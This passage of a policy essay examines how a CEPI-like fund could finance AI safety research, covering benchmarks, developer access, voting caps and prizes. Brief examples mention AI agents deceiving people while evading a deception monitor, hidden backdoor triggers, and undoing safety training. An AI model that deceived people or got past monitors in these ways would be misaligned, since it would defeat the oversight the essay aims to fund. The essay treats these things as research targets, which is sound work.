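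Rivalry between governments is probably harder to overcome in AI than in health. Governments competed for COVID-19 doses, but none saw a Lassa vaccine as a source of national power. Chatham House points out that most leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, and that starting an international body is arguably harder now than when European governments founded CERN. A fund might therefore have to begin with allied governments, or with research that gives no member an advantage.

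### No accepted test that an AI system is safe

Valneva knew what it had to demonstrate to get a licence for its chikungunya vaccine, even though that evidence later proved incomplete. AI safety researchers have no equivalent target, and Koivula and Tlaie wrote in 2025 that the field still needed standards for sufficient evidence in an assessment.

Many of the available tests also measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave dozens of language models a capability score each, based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and one near zero would mean they were unrelated.

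MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between two capability tests. A fund that rewarded researchers for better MT-Bench scores would mostly be paying for more capable models. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report its correlation with capability. A high correlation is a useful warning, but a test with a low one may still be bad. The models in their study are now old, so a fund would have to repeat the calculation with current ones.

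Test results also go out of date because developers keep changing their systems, whereas a licensed vaccine stays the same until its manufacturer asks to change it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before.

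The best argument for using CEPI's model even though AI safety lacks good tests is that vaccine researchers did not always have them either. CEPI helped pay for one in its chikungunya programme, and an AI fund could likewise spend its first years on measurement. The AI fund's task would be harder, because vaccine researchers can expose vaccinated animals to a virus and see whether they fall ill, while nobody can yet check whether a safety test predicts the behaviour of a much more capable system that has not been built.

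### Developers make the systems and control access to them

AI developers create the systems that safety researchers study, whereas drug companies did not create Lassa fever. This strengthens the case for asking developers to pay for the research. Letting them choose the research is harder to justify, since a study may conclude that a company should delay or withdraw its main product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from thoroughly investigating or publicising findings that could hurt sales or bring stricter regulation.

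Developers also decide what outsiders can examine. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually get limited access, little technical information and only days to do their work. While a Lassa researcher can collect samples from patients without asking a vaccine company, nobody can study an unreleased AI model without its developer's consent.

This dependence varies by topic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that developing better methods for interpreting a model's internal workings does not require the largest models. Universities can do this work on smaller or freely available ones. Tests of whether a new model is dangerous, however, have to use that model. A fund without developers' cooperation could still support a good deal of basic research, but it would struggle to learn much about the systems people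 are about to use.

### Research that developers would pay for anyway

Unlike companies that could work on the diseases CEPI targets, AI developers already have several reasons to pay for safety research themselves. Delaney and colleagues write that it can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations and make its products more useful. They assigned topics to 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

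| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpreting models' internal workings | 24% |
| Reliability in unusual situations | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3% |
| Small models built to show deception or similar behaviour | 1% |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0% |

They did not expect companies to gain much more reason to work on the last three topics, which are the closest counterpart to CEPI's neglected diseases. The count leaves out unpublished research, and companies' priorities may have changed since 2024. A fund would therefore need a newer survey before choosing its topics and, given CEPI's experience with Zika and Ebola, regular updates afterwards.

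If a fund ignores what companies are doing, its money may replace theirs. For example, if it spends US$10 million on human feedback research and developers cut their own spending on it by US$8 million in response, the fund has added only US$2 million of research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint international project could discourage leading laboratories from doing their own safety research. It recommends giving the laboratories' researchers dual appointments or advisory roles, which would also help the project learn what the laboratories already do.

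Another difficulty is that safety research can make AI systems more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique, but Delaney and colleagues note that it also made models more helpful to users. A better way of controlling an AI system may also persuade a company to build a more powerful one, whereas a better Lassa vaccine does not make the virus more infectious.

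A fund that refused to support anything that improves capabilities would lose some valuable work. Safety methods only help if developers adopt them, and developers are more likely to adopt methods that also improve their products. It seems more sensible to ask whether a project would improve safety more than ordinary product development would. If it would, but a company would also profit from it, the company can pay for it.

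### Five-year plans and faster models

CEPI and Gavi raise money for five years at a time, but AI systems can change a great deal in one year. METR (2026), a research non-profit, measures progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. The length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days if the calculation starts in 2024.

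UK AISI found a similar pace in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded that trend too. The table shows what would happen if these rates continued.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
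|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | About 640 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | About 16,000 times |
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 34 times | About 7,000 times |

The five-year figures illustrate how little a fund can know about the systems its researchers will be studying at the end of a five-year plan; they are not forecasts. Even the two-year figure is uncertain. METR's margin of error for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives growth of 23 to 113 times over two years.

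Some research would be out of date before a normal grant ended. If models could handle one-hour tasks when a two-year project began, then on METR's trend since 2023 they would handle tasks of about two days by the time it ended. METR had this problem with its own tests. It increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but the latest models could still complete most of the suite. The newest models AISI tested succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks.

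Slow selection adds to the problem. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled 14 to 16 weeks between opening the call and telling applicants the result. This is quick for a research funder but longer than one doubling at METR's most recent rate.

However, a fund should still give some long grants. Theoretical work on incentives or oversight may stay relevant through many generations of models, and good researchers are unlikely to leave a secure job for six months of funding. The fund can ask contributors to commit for five years but decide much more often how to use the money. For example, it could promise a team three years of salaries, review the team's topic every six months, and keep part of the budget for unforeseen questions.

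Contributions in kind need the same flexibility. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), Nvidia has pledged computing for five years, worth an average of US$50 million a year. The pledge gives researchers some certainty, but they cannot pay salaries with computing and may need a different kind by the fifth year.

### Who could block a grant in a US$100 million fund

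Suppose an AI safety fund has US$100 million. One developer gave US$40 million, another US$20 million, a government US$20 million, a foundation US$15 million and a small state US$5 million. The fund wants to spend US$5 million on a study of how easily attackers can undo the safety training of commercial models. Both developers oppose the grant, and the other three contributors support it.

CEPI's investors vote only on commitments above US$100 million, or about 3% of its plan for 2027–2031. The same share of this smaller fund would be US$2.8 million, so the study would need the contributors' approval. Three of the five votes favor it, but they represent only 40% of the money. CEPI's double majority rule requires more than half of the votes and more than half of the money, so the developers can block the study with their 60%.

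Neither developer could do this alone, since even the larger one would need the support of the other developer, the government or the foundation. But the two developers are likely to agree on a study that could embarrass both.

A board like CEPI's, where eight of the 12 members are independent, could outvote the developers even if they held two of the four contributors' seats. But CEPI's board votes on a large commitment only after the Investors Council has approved it, so the developers could still block the study in the council. To prevent this, the AI fund would have to give contributors only an advisory role on individual grants or require their approval only for much larger ones.

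Developers may sometimes have a good reason to object to a grant. They might know that the study would repeat unpublished work, or that its results would give criminals working instructions. They can explain this to the board without having the power to block the grant.

The fund could also copy GHIT and take away the companies' votes on grants. This would remove the companies' veto but give the government one, because the government gave exactly half of the US$40 million from the three remaining contributors. If it opposed a grant, the foundation and the small state would have two of the three votes but only half of the money, and the rule requires more than half.

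Giving one government a veto may be nearly as bad as giving one to two companies, particularly if the research concerns that government's own use of AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would monitor AI systems for signs of loss of control. It recommends relying mainly on philanthropic money, partly because national interests make government funding problematic for an organisation that has to monitor domestic as well as foreign systems.

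The fund can solve both problems by limiting how much of each contribution counts in a vote, while still receiving and spending the full amount. CEPI sets a precedent by counting older contributions at half their value. The table shows how a limit would change the result.

| Who votes | Who opposes the grant | Limit per contributor (US$ million) | Counted money against | Counted money in favour | Result |
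|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Both developers | None | 60 | 40 | Blocked |
| All five | Both developers | 20 | 40 | 40 | Blocked |
| All five | Both developers | 15 | 30 | 35 | Approved |
| Government, foundation, small state | Government | None | 20 | 20 | Blocked |
| Government, foundation, small state | Government | 15 | 15 | 20 | Approved |

In this example, any limit below US$20 million removes both vetoes, but a limit of exactly US$20 million removes neither. A fund should therefore calculate a limit's effect on its actual contributors before choosing one, and recalculate whenever a contributor joins or leaves.

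Contributors could get around the limit by splitting their money. If the second developer gave US$10 million directly and US$10 million through a foundation it controlled, both sums would count in full under a limit of US$15 million. The developers would then have US$35 million of the counted money, the same as their opponents, and three of the six votes, enough to block the study again. *Signals in the Noise* warns that company money passed through intermediary foundations recreates the dependency. The fund would need to treat connected contributors as one and ask foundations where their money came from.

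Credits for computing or models, such as those promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab, create a similar problem because the contributor sets their price. A fund could accept such credits but count only cash in its votes. This would not always prevent developers from blocking a study. In the US$100 million example, if half of the larger developer's contribution were credits, the two developers would still have provided US$40 million of the US$80 million in cash, enough to block the study.

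None of these rules would stop the developers, who supply 60% of the money, from leaving. The United States obtained commitments from Gavi even when it had no vote. To reduce this risk, the fund could limit companies to a third of its budget. With US$40 million from the other contributors, it could then accept only US$20 million from the two developers, leaving US$60 million to spend instead of US$100 million. Whether the limit is worth the smaller budget depends on how much of the research the developers would dislike. They have little reason to interfere with a mathematics project, but more reason to interfere with tests of their own products.

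### Publication, model access and shared tools

Any number of developers can use a safety finding at once, and nobody has to manufacture it, so an AI fund's access terms would differ from CEPI's. The terms would mainly need to ensure that researchers can study the right systems and that others can use what they learn.

Safety findings should normally be published. Ho and colleagues proposed that an international project publish its safety findings for everyone and license other commercially valuable inventions to member states at affordable prices. The licensing would give governments a reason to join, and it resembles CEPI's revenue-sharing terms.

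Some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish immediately. The contract could give developers a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to fix a problem before the researchers describe it. Developers should not be able to extend that period on their own, or they could suppress a result indefinitely. The 12 months that CEPI's chikungunya contracts allowed for submitting results would be too long, because on METR's trend since 2023, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about sevenfold in that time.

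Access to models could have its own standard terms. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels, which a fund could write into its agreements.

| Level | What researchers can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, with minimal background information | Minor updates and models with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, with substantial background information | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
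| AL3 | Examine and modify the model in full, with comprehensive information about it | Very large advances, or tests that will decide whether a company releases a model |

The agreement would also have to specify how much time researchers get and how long the developer keeps the tested version available. Other scientists cannot repeat a study if the system it examined is no longer available. When METR updated its measurements, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer public.

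Developers have reasonable concerns about deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider these risks manageable with measures such as temporary accounts, secure rooms and non-disclosure agreements. The fund would need to check that any non-disclosure agreement protects the model's design without preventing researchers from publishing their conclusions.

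A fund cannot secure model access the way CEPI secures vaccine doses. CEPI funds the company that makes the vaccine, so it can attach conditions to the funding. An AI fund would usually pay a university or non-profit, and the developer that owns the model may not be part of the contract. A developer that contributes to the fund could promise, in its contribution agreement, to give access to every project the fund approves. If it could refuse individual requests, it could veto research even without a vote.

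Developers that do not contribute would owe the fund nothing, although they could read its published findings. Regulation may help. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate". A fund could test what level of access researchers need, and regulators could then use the results.

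Shared tools are easier to arrange. In January 2026 METR reported that it had moved its tests from its in-house software to Inspect, a free and widely used program from UK AISI. AISI announced in June that it would release more of its research software. A fund could require its recipients to publish their testing code so that the next team does not have to build everything again.

Shared tools have drawbacks. When METR compared the two programs on the same tasks, two of the five models scored significantly higher with the old one. Such differences would be harder to notice if everyone used a single program. Developers could also train their models on published tests, so a fund might publish its software but keep some test questions secret.

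### Stage gates without a licence at the end

The Alignment Project's monthly payments are a mild form of staged funding, because recipients must first report on agreed milestones. At the end, AISI's team checks a final report to decide whether the project delivered the promised work. Such reports can show that researchers did what they planned, but not whether the idea is worth funding further.

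CEPI's gates are useful because a vaccine candidate can clearly fail, for instance by not protecting animals. Some AI safety projects can have similar tests. Suppose a team is building a monitor that detects deception by AI agents:

- After four months, the monitor has to find deception that the researchers deliberately trained into a small model.
- After eight months, a second team tests it on models that the first team has never seen.
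- After a year, specialists try to make one of the newest models deceive people without the monitor noticing.

At each gate, reviewers would compare the monitor with a simpler method, such as having another AI model read the agent's messages. They would also check whether a developer had started to fund the same work. If a company was ready to take over a successful monitor, the fund could spend its money elsewhere.

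Rigid gates would suit theoretical research poorly. A mathematician may spend a year showing that a promising approach cannot work, which could save other researchers a lot of time. Delaney and colleagues argue that research success is hard to predict, and that funders should often support unlikely projects with very large potential benefits. For theoretical work, reviewers could ask what the team has learned and whether the next question still matters.

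The people who advise a project should not decide whether it passes. At the Alignment Project, the research sponsors who helped shape a proposal may later help monitor the work. They could explain the results to a separate panel, which would make the decision.

### Paying for results that are hard to measure

Pull funding depends even more on measurement. Gavi's contributors could specify a pneumococcal vaccine in a contract, but they could not have done the same for "a safe AI system".

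Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody knows who will find a solution but everyone can recognise it. He thinks the most promising area is hardware for verifying how companies use their computing power. For example, a fund could promise to buy a set number of devices that prevent a data centre from training new models but let it run existing ones. This promise would be fairly similar to the vaccine commitment, because engineers could test whether a device meets the specification.

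Some software problems also have answers that judges can check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered US$50,000 in a competition to find a hidden trigger in an AI model. The organisers had placed the trigger themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. A prize for controlling untrustworthy AI systems could require entrants to use a weaker model to catch a stronger model's harmful actions, with a minimum success rate and a computing limit.

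Such prizes reward what their rules specify, and *pulling on ai safety with money*, an essay in favour of pull funding, concedes that competitors will concentrate on that. A team could win by finding every trigger of the kind the organisers used without learning how to detect other kinds. Organisers can make this harder by changing the models and keeping the final tests secret.

Competitors also have a reason to hide their methods until they win, which would undermine a fund's publication rules. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and instructive failures, provided the winners share what they found.

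Many small laboratories could not afford to compete for a prize without an advance. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of winning US$1 million and needs US$300,000 to do the work. Its expected winnings are US$200,000, so it would lose money on average. If the fund advanced it US$150,000, the team would risk only US$150,000 of its own money and could expect to gain US$50,000. But the fund would have to select teams for these grants, and avoiding that selection is one of the main attractions of a prize.

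Delaney is pessimistic about writing detailed rules for a prize in alignment itself. A panel of experts could instead choose the most useful completed work. The panel would have the advantage of seeing the results, but it would otherwise make much the same judgements as a grant committee, and it might reward impressive papers over useful ones.

A commenter on Delaney's essay proposed giving judges more time. Ten successive juries would review each of ten years, and each jury would award US$10 million to the people who had done most to make things go well in that year. The first jury would decide one year later and the last ten years later. The prizes would cost US$1 billion in total, but a US$100 million fund could do the same with prizes of US$1 million. Later juries could correct earlier ones once they knew which methods had worked, but researchers would still need grants in the meantime.
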